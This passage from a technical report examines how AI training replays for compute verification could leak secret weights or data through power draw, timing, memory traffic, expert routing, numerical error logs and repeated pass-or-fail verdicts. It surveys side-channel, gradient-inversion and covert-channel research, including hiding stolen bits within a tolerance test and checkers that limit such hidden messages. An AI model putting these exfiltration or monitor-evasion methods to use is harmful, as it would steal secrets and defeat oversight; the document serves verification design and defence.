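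*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that an operator could hide a great deal of undeclared work from an auditor with a trustworthy power meter, which at first seems to favor a Prover. On an A100, the operator could save energy by running the declared work on numbers that cause little switching, then use the saved energy for hidden work. In a test, the hidden work reached 41% of the machine's capacity. The theoretical worst case was 116%, which is above 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

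The analysis uses only the total energy over a period, and very different computations can have the same total. This partly explains the result above, and it also protects secrets. If a meter can distinguish 1,000 levels, each reading holds at most ten bits, so readings for 1,000 segments hold at most 10,000 bits. This is ten times the limit for pass-or-fail verdicts, but the weights are 800 million times larger.

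The other reasons don't carry over to replay. The operator in that study picks number values, formats and clock speeds to confuse the auditor, whereas a Prover in a replay must reproduce the recorded arithmetic. The study also leaves out how power changes over time, which can reveal the rhythm and the boundaries between layers. The dependence of energy on number values hinders only someone counting operations, and attacks on weights use it. With the format held fixed, changing the values altered the energy per operation by a factor of up to about 1.9.

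Extra knowledge also removes much of the ambiguity. When the auditor could rerun the declared work and several other restrictions applied, the study's worst case fell from 116% to about 6%. A Verifier in a replay starts with much of this knowledge.

### From one chip to a replay cluster

Keeping the training data secret may be the best protection for the weights in a replay. Correlation analysis needs known inputs, and the Verifier holds only hashes of the data. A language model also first converts each word-part into a list of learned numbers, which are themselves secret weights. Even if the Verifier guessed that a segment contained some public text, it would have to recover those numbers before starting on the first layer.

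This protection is much weaker if the Prover has fine-tuned a public model, because the attacker then knows the starting weights and there may be little left to steal. Horvath and colleagues had models fine-tuned with LoRA in mind for their long-range attack. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains only a small set of additional weights. The training data may then be the more valuable secret. Their antenna detected a difference between fixed and random inputs to Llama in 50,000 traces, but this only shows that some information about the inputs escapes. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) goes further and targets the prompts and output of language models on small devices. In a replay, though, the attacker would usually get only one measurement of each training text.

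Running most of the 1,000 sampled segments only once gives the weights only limited protection. Training changes the weights slightly at every update, so the attacker can't simply average over a long segment. But a single update on a large model often processes millions of tokens with the same weights. If the attacker knew the inputs, Kraken's method of combining several uses of one weight could in principle exploit this reuse.

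The number of chips matters mainly if the sensor is far from them. A meter on the shared supply of 1,000 equally busy chips records the fluctuations of all of them. If the fluctuations are independent, the correlation with any one chip falls by a factor of about 32, and the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many traces. If the chips hold copies of the same weights, this could partly offset the loss of correlation, but only for an attacker who knows the data on each chip.

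A sensor beside each chip avoids the problem of separating the signals of several chips. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a machine with several, as long as the power cables were more than seven millimetres apart. Weights are harder to recover, because large matrices keep many processing units inside the chip busy at once. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attack on a data-centre GPU might need several probes on each chip. An inspector on an escorted visit could hardly install these unnoticed, but a Verifier that built the machine could include them from the start or use a hidden transmitter instead.

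Even in Prover-trusted replay, the Verifier may have a legitimate reason to ask for sensors, because it can't otherwise be sure which program ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests such an arrangement on an H200. The Verifier owns a current probe that takes about 200,000 readings per second, and compares the readings with earlier recordings of permitted work. In a replay room, the same probe would give the Verifier a detailed recording of a computation on secret weights and data.

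The sensor's speed is the most valuable term for the Prover to negotiate. Most of the H200's signal lay below one megahertz. If the part that depends on secrets had a hundredth of the noise's power, Shannon's formula would allow up to 14,000 bits per second from a probe that covers this whole range. A meter that takes two readings per second covers only one hertz. Even with a signal a million times stronger than the noise, it could carry at most 20 bits per second, or about 72,000 bits in an hour. That is far too little to leak the weights, but close to the 80,000 bits in the ten-kilobyte training recipe.

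## Laboratory measurements of timing and memory access

Many leaks from AI hardware can be observed without an antenna or power probe. An observer can run a program on the same machine to measure how long operations take and see which parts of memory they use, or attach a device to a cable to monitor its traffic. Researchers have used such observations to recover the architecture of image networks, the illness named in a medical prompt and most of the text of a chatbot's answers. Weights have been much harder to recover, except when they crossed a cable unencrypted.

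### How timing and memory traffic depend on secrets

A program's running time depends on its data when the data determine which work can be skipped. For instance, some chips skip multiplications by zero, and some networks stop early once the confidence score for an answer is high enough. Running time can also depend on earlier work, because recently used data may still be in a cache, a small and fast store close to the processor, where the next program that needs the data can read it sooner.

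Memory traffic can leak information even when its contents are encrypted. A processor sends the memory an address with each request, and encryption usually hides the data but not the address. While running a network, the processor only reads a layer's weights, but it writes the layer's output and then reads it back as the input to the next layer. Anyone who sees the addresses can therefore find where each layer ends and work out the layer's size from the length of each block of data.

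The Verifier could observe timing and memory access in a replay room from several positions. The attacker in this research is usually a stranger renting space on the same server. A replay room has no such customers, but the Verifier might supply a driver or monitoring program, which would run on the same machine as the secrets. It might also have a device on the bus that connects a processor to its GPUs, or on the network between machines. If it has nothing in the room, it sees at most when each job ends.

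### Architecture and layer sizes

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) reviews several attacks that recovered a network's architecture. In one of them, Cache Telepathy, the attacker's program ran on the same processor as the network and measured which parts of a shared mathematics library were in the cache. This revealed the sizes of the matrices that the network multiplied. Knowing these sizes cut the number of possible architectures for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. If all the architectures were equally likely at the start, the attacker learned about 146 of the 155 bits needed to identify the right one.

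Another attack, Leaky DNN, worked on a shared GPU. The attacker's program timed the delays as the GPU switched between jobs, and the researchers used these delays to reconstruct two well-known image networks with high precision. A third attack used only the addresses and timing of memory accesses on custom AI chips that kept all their data encrypted. It narrowed the candidates for AlexNet, an early image network, to 24.

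Most of this work concerns image networks. Mohammadi and colleagues report that little research has covered transformers (the networks behind today's language models) or training across many devices. A large language model may be an easier target in one respect, because it usually repeats the same block many times, so an observer has only a few sizes to work out.

### GateBleed

In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) obtained information about a model's data and internal decisions from how a processor saves power. They studied Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in Intel's recent server processors. The processor switches the unit off in stages when no program is using it, and must wake it before the next multiplication.

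On a server with a Xeon Gold 5420+ processor, the same instruction took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been in use. As the pauses between uses grew longer, it took 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles (about ten microseconds). The values in the matrices did not affect the timing, and the five stages remained when the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed.

The delay depends on how recently a program used the AMX unit, so an attacker's program on the same processor core can time its own multiplication and tell whether the model has just done one. The delays were visible even when AMX ran inside an SGX enclave, Intel's protected area for confidential code. Kalyanapu and colleagues also considered two attackers with no program on the server. One sends queries and times the replies, and the other times another user's network traffic.

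They tested three kinds of secret:

- **Early exits.** A small image network could stop early when it was confident. Both paths took essentially the same total time, yet the AMX delay revealed which one the network had taken in 99.72% of cases, over 20,000 trials.
- **Training data.** A 24-layer transformer could stop after layer 12. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their own training data, so an early stop suggests that the input was one of them. The attack classified 81% of inputs correctly, catching 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagging 16% of the others.
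- **Routing.** A model sent each input to one of two sub-networks of different depths. When the depths differed by at least eight layers, the attack always identified the right one. Accuracy fell to 82% at a difference of four layers and to 46%, no better than a coin toss, at two.

These accuracies are weak evidence about leakage from a replay. A standard training step runs every layer on every example, so it has no early exits. In most large models with several sub-networks, the sub-networks are all the same size. GPUs would also do nearly all the matrix multiplication, leaving AMX only the work that stays on the main processor. Kalyanapu and colleagues expect similar leaks from the matrix units in GPUs, but they tested only AMX.

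GateBleed is probably a greater concern as a covert channel. Kalyanapu and colleagues combined it with Spectre, a known class of processor flaw, to send data from a server's memory across a busy network at one bit every 15 seconds. At that rate, sending the ten-kilobyte training recipe would take two weeks, but sending the thirty training settings would take only 25 minutes. The receiver has to time the server's responses, so a replay room that releases everything at a fixed time would block this channel.

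A firmware update from the server maker Lenovo closed the most serious variants in June 2024. Keeping the unit awake all the time removes the delays. This raised power use by up to 12%, which a Prover could easily accept for a replay lasting a few hours.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, in each of its layers. A router picks a few experts to process each token (a word or part of a word). The choice depends on the token and the surrounding text, so a record of the choices can reveal the text.

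In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) measured how much text can be recovered from a model's choices of experts. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that picks four of 32 experts in each layer. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text and the model's expert choices for that text. Given only the expert choices for new 32-token passages, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens.

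Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, and the routing record can hold far more. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32, so each layer's choice can carry about 15 bits and all 24 layers together about 363. Nuriyev and Kulp used real text to estimate an upper limit of 206 bits per token.

Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the complete routing record. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how a program on the same machine could obtain much of it. They attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which picks six of 64 experts in each layer, on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. They used the chip's performance counters, which needed no administrator rights, and traces of recent memory use in its address-lookup cache. The attacker's program also had to share the model's software library with the victim.

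The GPU attack reconstructed 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers, and a similar attack on an ordinary processor reconstructed 92.8%. For short medical prompts that followed a known template, both attacks picked the right illness from a list of 116 in 99.8% of cases. When the prompts were free-form, Ding and colleagues identified the illness in only 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of longer ones, even with a perfect record of the routing.

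Training is more like reading a prompt than writing an answer. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so an observer can see which experts handled each token. When it reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and the observer sees only how many went to each expert. A training step also processes its tokens together, but in a far larger batch.

DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 26 layers with 64 experts each, so an observer who sees only how many tokens each expert processed gets 1,664 counts. In a training batch of four million tokens, each count takes at most 22 bits, so all of them together hold fewer than 37,000 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per token. That is far too little to reconstruct the text, though it might be enough to tell whether the batch was mostly computer code.

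The limit is much looser for an observer who can see each chip separately. If one chip handles a single sequence of 4,096 tokens at a time, the same 1,664 counts could hold up to about 20,000 bits, or nearly five bits per token. The counts depend on each other, so the observer would learn less in practice, but could still learn enough to recognise a known document.

A device on the network might also be able to estimate the counts. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on algorithms for running language models, large deployments spread the experts over many GPUs. At every mixture-of-experts layer, tokens travel to their experts' GPUs and back, and GPUs with little work wait for the busiest one. The amount of traffic on each cable and the duration of each step therefore depend on the routing, even if the traffic is encrypted. Nuriyev and Kulp note that an attacker on such a cluster may only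 need to detect which GPU is active at each moment.

To turn routing into text, a Verifier would also need a decoder that works on the Prover's model. Nuriyev and Kulp trained their decoder on the model they attacked and did not test it on others. To train one for a secret model, the Verifier would first need known text with matching routing records, and the router changes during training. Public documents in the training data might supply some examples, if the Verifier could tell which segments contained them.

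### Weight values

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recovered complete models, including every weight, from traffic on the PCIe bus that connects a computer's main processor to its GPU. They attached a commercial analyser to the bus and recorded the traffic while a model classified a single image. Although only 1–2% of the packets were useful and NVIDIA had not published their format, the researchers rebuilt each of three image networks in five to 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

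This was closer to wiretapping than to a side channel, because the weights crossed the bus unencrypted. A replay of a segment also begins by loading the saved weights, so in the running example the full terabyte would cross the buses of the replay cluster. If that traffic was unencrypted, a device the Verifier had placed there could copy the whole model, and the seal on the room would be the only remaining protection.

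An observer can learn much less when memory is encrypted. The attack on AlexNet's encrypted memory also revealed the ratio of each weight to its bias, a constant that the network adds to the result, but not the weights themselves. This worked because the chip didn't store outputs of zero. The attackers adjusted the inputs until an output switched between zero and non-zero, and each switch gave them an equation for the weights. In a replay, the Prover's commitments fix the inputs in advance, so the Verifier can't adjust them.

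### Data-independent execution

Cryptographers prevent timing leaks with constant-time code, which executes the same instructions whatever the secret is. Data-independent execution extends this to everything an outsider can observe, including memory addresses and the size and timing of transfers. If all of these are the same for every possible secret, an outsider can't learn anything about the secret by observing them.

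Training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, comes close to this without special effort. The software fixes the matrix sizes in advance, and those sizes determine which addresses the chip uses and how many multiplications it performs. The constant running times in the main A100 tests by Bhalachandra and colleagues are consistent with this.

Power differences can still cause timing differences if a chip slows its clock to stay within a power limit. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite Hertzbleed, an attack on ordinary processors that exploited this effect. Locking the clock speed can suppress the effect, and a Prover could do that during a replay without changing the arithmetic.

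A training step takes longer when its texts are longer, because the work of comparing every token in a text with every other grows with the square of the text's length. Padding all texts to the same length hides this difference but wastes some computation. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates answers of varying length, and if a replay has to generate them again, its duration depends on the longest answer.

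Sparsity, the practice of skipping calculations that involve zeros or make little difference, also makes the computation depend on the data. In *Privado* (2018), researchers observed memory accesses at the layers where two small image networks replace negative numbers with zero. The code branched differently for active and inactive neurons, which let the researchers predict the labels of encrypted images with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (2021), Wu, Tiwari and colleagues inferred the outputs of networks that skip unimportant calculations as they run.

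How much such differences reveal depends on how finely the observer can time the work. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who controls a cloud server's operating system but sees only encrypted images. By timing each small job that a network sent to an AMD GPU, they could tell which of two classes an image belonged to with 78% accuracy. With only the total running time, they did little better than guessing. This is reassuring for a Prover whose Verifier sees only when each replay ends. In early tests, the attack was also much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs, which most AI developers use.

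Processing many images at once did not remove the signal. When Hunt and colleagues ran batches of 32 images, they could identify which of four classes was the main one in 65.4% of cases if every image in the batch belonged to that class. With an even mix of the four classes, accuracy fell to 29.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training batches are usually well mixed, which should help the Prover.

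Hunt and colleagues' defence sent commands and data to the GPU at a fixed rate and in fixed sizes, with dummy messages to fill the gaps. It slowed the training of three image networks by 10–22%, which is modest for a replay. But the prototype sent all data between GPUs through the user's own computer, and direct links between GPUs were left to future work. Large training runs exchange data over such links at every step.

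Removing the dependence on routing would slow the computation more than removing any of the others. For a model that normally uses two of its 16 experts, Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that running all 16 and discarding the unused results would take up to eight times as long. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding randomness to the routing instead, but in a replay that would change the calculation and could make an honest segment fail the tolerance test. They also suggest dummy work, which would leave the results unchanged. A Prover could also accept the eightfold slowdown more easily than a company serving customers, because a replay repeats only a small part of the run.

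## Experiments on recorded numerical errors and tolerance tests

The small numerical errors that a tolerance test accepts can help identify the chip and software that the Prover used. No published experiment appears to have recovered weights or training data from these errors, but nobody seems to have tried this on a replay of a training run. A compromised machine could also hide some information in errors that still pass the test.

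### Why honest replays differ

Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the only whole numbers it can store between 256 and 512 are even. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens with 16,777,216 in place of 256.

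A large model adds up thousands of products for every entry in a matrix, and a GPU splits each sum among many threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the additions as a tree. Each thread adds its own numbers, the threads in a group combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the shape of this tree can change the last digits of the result.

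The chip fixes how products are grouped at the lowest level of the sum. An A100, for example, adds eight products to the running total in one step, and other generations group them differently. Above that level, the order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software libraries choose a kernel according to the sizes of the matrices, which change with the batch size. The order also depends on the parallel layout, which determines the partial sums each chip calculates before the chips combine their results.

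These differences can grow well beyond the last digit. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which changing the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites another test in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the word it rated most likely.

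Very little of this numerical variation is random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran trained models with unmodified software on several NVIDIA chips. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip model, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size stayed the same, even on different chips of the same model. The only randomness in these tests came from atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. It affected only some models with weights compressed to integers.

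Most of the error in an honest replay is a repeatable effect of some difference between the original and replay set-ups, so the error can reveal something about the original set-up.

### What errors reveal about the machine

Cankaya calls rounding errors a fingerprint of the hardware and software. Upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal numbers by 1–5%. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the method of calculating attention (the step that relates each token to the others) and then the chip model. Batch size and the division of work among chips usually mattered less.

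The effects of separate mismatches roughly added up, so correcting one mismatch reduced the total error. Cankaya used this feedback while building a program that imitates a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. A Verifier who receives error magnitudes could use the same feedback to work out the Prover's set-up one setting at a time, whereas a verdict of "failed" alone would not show which guess came closer.

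Given the right details, the finished program exactly matched the output of four models of GPU for one type of block in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. It also reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers for the more complicated attention block in a test with 4,000 tokens.

Keeping standard software secret offers little protection. Yang and colleagues used performance measurements and numerical experiments to reconstruct the order of additions in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication. Their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent chips, except where a bug they found in cuBLAS affected the results.

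Experimenters have an advantage over a Verifier because they can choose the inputs. One test in *Hawkeye* (2026) makes a GPU add 1, −1 and a very small number, then shrinks that number until it disappears from the answer. The point at which it disappears shows how many digits the chip keeps internally. A Verifier can't run this test on the Prover's records, but it can run it on its own chips to learn what each chip model's errors look like.

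Some differences show up without such carefully chosen inputs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a study of tolerance tests for GPU programs, measured sums of positive numbers on two GPUs and found that both gave totals slightly too small. The errors were consistent with the RTX PRO 6000 cutting off digits after every 16 products and the A100 doing so after every eight.

The fingerprint has limits, though. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, found that the matrix units in the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, have the same numerical features as those in the A100. In Cankaya's tests, the batch size stopped affecting how a model processed its prompt once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The text of other requests in the batch never affected the numbers for the first request.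 This is reassuring about customer records processed by a finished model, but a training update combines all the examples in its batch by design.

Even a perfect fingerprint contains little information. Identifying one of a million equally likely set-ups takes about 20 bits, and the Prover may have to declare most of the set-up for the replay anyway. The exceptions are custom kernels and unusual layouts, which a developer may regard as trade secrets.

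### Gradient differences and training data

The most detailed tests of a tolerance for training are in *OVIG*, which compares gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that the training program uses to adjust each weight. After replaying a segment, the checker calculates one gradient from the recorded end state and another from the replayed end state, using the same batch of data. It then subtracts one from the other.

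A single total could hide a large change to a few weights, so the test uses percentiles. It takes 23 percentiles of the absolute differences and 23 of the relative differences, and each of the 46 numbers must stay below its own limit. The limits come from honest replays on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Limits set during the first 100 training steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps.

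With the limits tripled, the test still detected every shortcut tried, such as leaving out a tenth of a batch. In the language-model experiment, changing a single token of an input raised the differences to about 700 times the limit on average. The error magnitudes are therefore very sensitive to the data. *OVIG* doesn't measure how much the magnitudes would reveal about the data, because its checkers already have the data and the protocol offers no privacy during an audit.

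Gradients can reveal the text a model was trained on. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who knows the model and sees a gradient searches for the text that would have produced it. Much of the research on these attacks concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of their data. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the first attacks on text borrowed methods developed for images and depended heavily on the initial guess. A later attack, LAMP, used a second language model to help recover the text.

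Recent attacks work very well on small batches. On models fine-tuned with LoRA, *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 98–99.8% of the tokens from batches of eight text sequences, depending on the dataset, and 42–52% from batches of 64. Li and Li (2026) report in *SOMP* that an attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. Longer sequences are also harder to recover. In *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), an attack on one sequence at a time recovered nearly all tokens in sequences of up to 40 tokens, and more than 70% in sequences of up to 55.

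A training batch of four million tokens holds nearly 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, each about 75 times as long as the longest in the *FedSpy-LLM* test. Reconstructing text from the combined gradient of such a batch is well beyond what these results demonstrate. Fine-tuning on small batches of short records, such as customer messages, is much closer to the conditions in which the attacks succeed.

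An error log should reveal far less to an attacker than a gradient does, because when a replay is honest, the subtraction cancels nearly all of the gradient and leaves rounding errors. But if the log lists both the absolute and the relative difference for the same weight, an attacker could divide the first by the second to get the size of the gradient for that weight, though not its sign. The percentiles in *OVIG* prevent this, because the test sorts the two lists separately and doesn't record which weight each number came from.

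Failed replays are riskier than successful ones. Suppose the Prover loads only nine-tenths of a batch by mistake, and the log records the signed difference in every weight after one simple update. That difference contains the gradient of the missing tenth, mixed with the average of the rest. If the missing part was a handful of short records, gradient inversion might recover some of their text. The Verifier has most reason to ask for detailed errors after a failure, but this is also when the Prover should be most reluctant to release them.

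### The size of the log

The table compares several possible outputs, with every error stored at 16 bits. A million errors take up two megabytes, whereas the result of one threshold test takes up one bit.

| Output for each segment | Size for one segment | Size for 1,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| One error magnitude | 16 bits | 2 kilobytes |
| The 46 percentiles in *OVIG* | 92 bytes | 92 kilobytes |
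| Errors for a sample of 200,000 weights | 400 kilobytes | 400 megabytes |
| A million errors | 2 megabytes | 2 gigabytes |
| Errors for 24.9 million weights | 50 megabytes | 50 gigabytes |

In one test, *OVIG* calculates percentiles for the 24.9 million trainable weights and finds that a random sample of 200,000 gives nearly the same limits about 200 times faster. Sampling can therefore make the log much smaller without weakening the check much. Publishing only the percentiles reduces the log further, to 92 kilobytes, but that is still enough in principle to hold the ten-kilobyte training recipe nine times.

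These sizes only set an upper limit on how much secret information an honest log contains. If a replay matches exactly, its million errors are all zero. The file still takes up two megabytes, but the Verifier learns from it only that the segment passed. In an inexact replay, many errors will be small multiples of the same few rounding steps, and errors with a common cause will resemble each other. Much of the remaining variation comes from the chips and software. The information about weights or data can't exceed the variation left after that, and nobody appears to have measured that amount.

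A log of numerical errors probably leaks some information about a model's weights, because rounding steps are larger for larger numbers. In bfloat16, neighbouring values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 1/256 apart between 0.5 and 1. If the recorded and replayed versions of a weight differ by one step, the error gives the size of the weight to within a factor of two. The log would be a very poor copy of the model, since it lacks the signs and most of the digits, but it might still show which parts of the model have unusually large weights.

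### Messages hidden within the tolerance

The ceiling matters much more if the replay machine is dishonest. A tolerance test accepts many slightly different results, and a machine that can choose among N of them can send log₂ N bits while still passing. If the Verifier built the machine and receives a log of a million errors, controlling one bit of each error is enough to send 125 kilobytes of stolen information, which could hold 12 copies of the training recipe.

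Releasing only the verdict prevents most of this leakage, because every accepted result then produces the same "passed". Some detail could still leak if the Verifier can change the threshold and repeat the test.

Rinberg and colleagues proved a limit on such hidden messages in a language model's replies. Their checker estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, given the known random seed and the usual numerical noise. If it flags any token with a likelihood below 2⁻ʳ, at most 2ʳ different tokens can escape a flag at each position, because the likelihoods add up to one. A thief who avoids flags can therefore send at most r bits per token.

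The true limit is often lower, because numerical noise rarely changes the choice of token. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to a small OpenAI model 20,000 times with the same seed, the replies diverged at only a few positions. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between the original run and the check. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three alternatives.

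Rinberg and colleagues then tested the method on four models, using 500 prompts. The likelihood estimates were imperfect, and on the largest model about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the worst possible score. A token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so the researchers added a second test. A token with a poor score counts as merely suspicious if it is among the model's top eight choices, and can then carry at most three bits. This second test brought the hidden capacity below 0.5% of the traffic. The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%.

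The theorem assumes an honest checker, a complete log of messages and no side channels. The two sides in a replay would be arguing about whether the checker is honest and whether there are side channels.

Karvonen and colleagues used similar scores to detect changes to a model. With 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the weights to four bits. They needed only two tokens when they used activation fingerprints, which condense the model's internal numbers at one token into a short list using random projections. These fingerprints depend directly on secret weights and data, so a Prover would want them compared inside the room.

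Their results also show why a poor match between machines creates more room for cheating. When the researchers accepted the normal variation of both A100 and H200 chips as honest for one 30-billion-parameter model, the method missed two small changes, one of them a slight increase in the randomness of the model's word choices. It detected both when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. A checker with more information about the original set-up can therefore use a tighter tolerance.

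### What changes for training

These limits concern finished models, which choose one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The same counting argument applies to a training segment, but the number of acceptable results is far larger because the result is a complete set of weights. If the tolerance left the last bit of each weight free, one saved state in the running example could hide a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. There appears to be no measured limit for saved states comparable to the one for replies. Data hidden this way can reach the Verifier only if the saved state, or detailed errors calculated from it, leaves the room.

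Numerical errors also build up over a training segment. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, split fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. They replayed sampled blocks inside an enclave that returned only the result of the check. The errors grew as the blocks covered more layers or steps.

A simple limit on the total distance between weights gives less protection as segments get longer. In a comparison in *OVIG*, an attacker altered the training of a 4-billion-parameter language model as far as this limit allowed, aiming to change 100 chosen predictions. None changed with one-step segments, 31% changed with 400-step segments, and all changed with 2,000-step segments. With the gradient percentile test, none changed at any of these lengths.

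Jin and colleagues similarly found that poisoning a model's weights required changes many times larger than the errors in honest replays. Both results are reassuring for a Verifier worried about sabotage, but they are much weaker evidence about leakage, because changing the last digit of a weight can carry a bit of information without noticeably affecting the model.

Higher precision helps less than it seems for the same reason. When Jin and colleagues checked finished models, calculating in 32-bit instead of bfloat16 made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. But the 32-bit format has 16 more bits, so it fits about 65,000 times as many values into the same interval. If the tolerance shrinks in line with the errors, roughly seven to 65 times as many values would still pass for each number as with bfloat16. To limit hidden messages, the parties would have to count the accepted values as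 well as measure the distance between them.

Training also uses operations that Cankaya's experiments left out. Some standard code for the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, uses atomic additions and can therefore give different results on identical machines. Yang and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided such variation and made the training of its V4 model repeatable to the last bit. In the backward pass, for example, each processor on the chip adds into a separate store, and the software combines the stores in a fixed order. Exact replay of a large training run therefore looks feasible if the developer plans for it.

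### Exact matching or a tolerance

With exact matching, the room only has to compare two hashes, so there is no range of accepted results in which to hide a message and no reason to keep an error log. A mismatch shows that the results differed but not by how much.

The replay system needs full details of the hardware and software. For finished models, Cankaya also requires the batch size at every step. Sharing this information poses little risk to the Prover in Prover-trusted replay, because the machine is its own, but in Verifier-trusted replay the Verifier's machine reads all of it. Even a replay device that isn't given the claimed result would need these details to reproduce it.

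Honest mistakes are also more likely to cause failures under exact matching. Yang and colleagues point out that updating a GPU's driver can change the arithmetic even if the program stays the same. The Prover would have to preserve every driver version it used, perhaps for years. A missing detail could make many honest segments fail, and the resulting investigation might expose more information than a tolerance test would have.

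Some of the disclosure becomes unnecessary if the calculation always gives the same result. *CertiSum* (2026), a method for bitwise-identical training across different platforms, distinguishes three properties: repeatability on one set-up, agreement across parallel layouts, and agreement across hardware. Fixing the order of additions is enough for the first two. For the third, *CertiSum* uses exact accumulation, which keeps enough digits to avoid rounding until the end. Every order of additions then gives the same answer, so the replay system doesn't need the original machine's order.

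Cankaya notes that a Verifier can't infer the batch size from the results if the kernels produce results that don't depend on it. That protects the Prover, but it is a drawback if the parties want to check the batch size. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on such a property.

A fixed order now slows computation less than it used to. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. In their own tests of kernels that sum long lists of numbers, 19 of 27 ran within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted version. Older methods of exact accumulation took several times as much work. A Prover has to choose one of these methods before training starts, because the replay must repeat the original arithmetic.

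Another way to get an exact match is to record how the original machine rounded its results. *OVIG* estimates that this would require nearly 1,150 times as much storage and data transfer as its own method, and 4.75 times as much extra computation.

Imitating the GPU on ordinary processors would avoid the need for matching chips, but it is too slow to replay much training. Cankaya estimates that roughly 30 processors could check 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens in a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A single training update on four million tokens needs about 60% as much computation as that audit. Replaying one update from each of the 1,000 sampled segments would take nearly 19,000 processors for a day.

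If only a pass or fail leaves the room, exact matching and a tolerance test can each leak at most one bit per segment. For a Prover worried about leakage, the main advantage of exact matching is that nobody has a reason to ask for the error log. This advantage matters a good deal if the Prover trusts the replay machine. If the Verifier built the machine, a tolerance test that keeps the error log inside the room may be safer than handing over valuable custom kernels.

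## Experiments on repeated pass-or-fail answers

A series of pass-or-fail verdicts on one segment can reveal the size of the error, even though a single verdict does not. Suppose the error lies between 0 and 1, and the Verifier may rerun the segment any number of times with any threshold. It starts at 0.5, then tries 0.25 if the segment passes or 0.75 if it fails. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so 20 verdicts fix the error to about one part in a million. If a log stores each error at 16 bits, 16 verdicts are enough to reconstruct an entry, so keeping the log inside the room would do very little to hide the errors.

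With a fixed threshold and a single run, the Verifier learns at most one bit about each segment. A cap of 1,000 verdicts per audit would allow the Verifier either to test 1,000 different segments or to measure the errors of 50 segments to one part in a million.

### Recovering a network from its labels

An image classifier that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", reveals almost as little per answer as a replay verdict. In a hard-label extraction attack, someone submits inputs to such a classifier and tries to work out its weights from the labels alone.

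Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, the boundary between "dog" inputs and "cat" inputs is flat except for bends where a neuron switches on or off. The position and angle of each bend depend on that neuron's weights. An attacker who locates enough bends can calculate the first layer's weights, then use them to calculate the second layer's, and so on.

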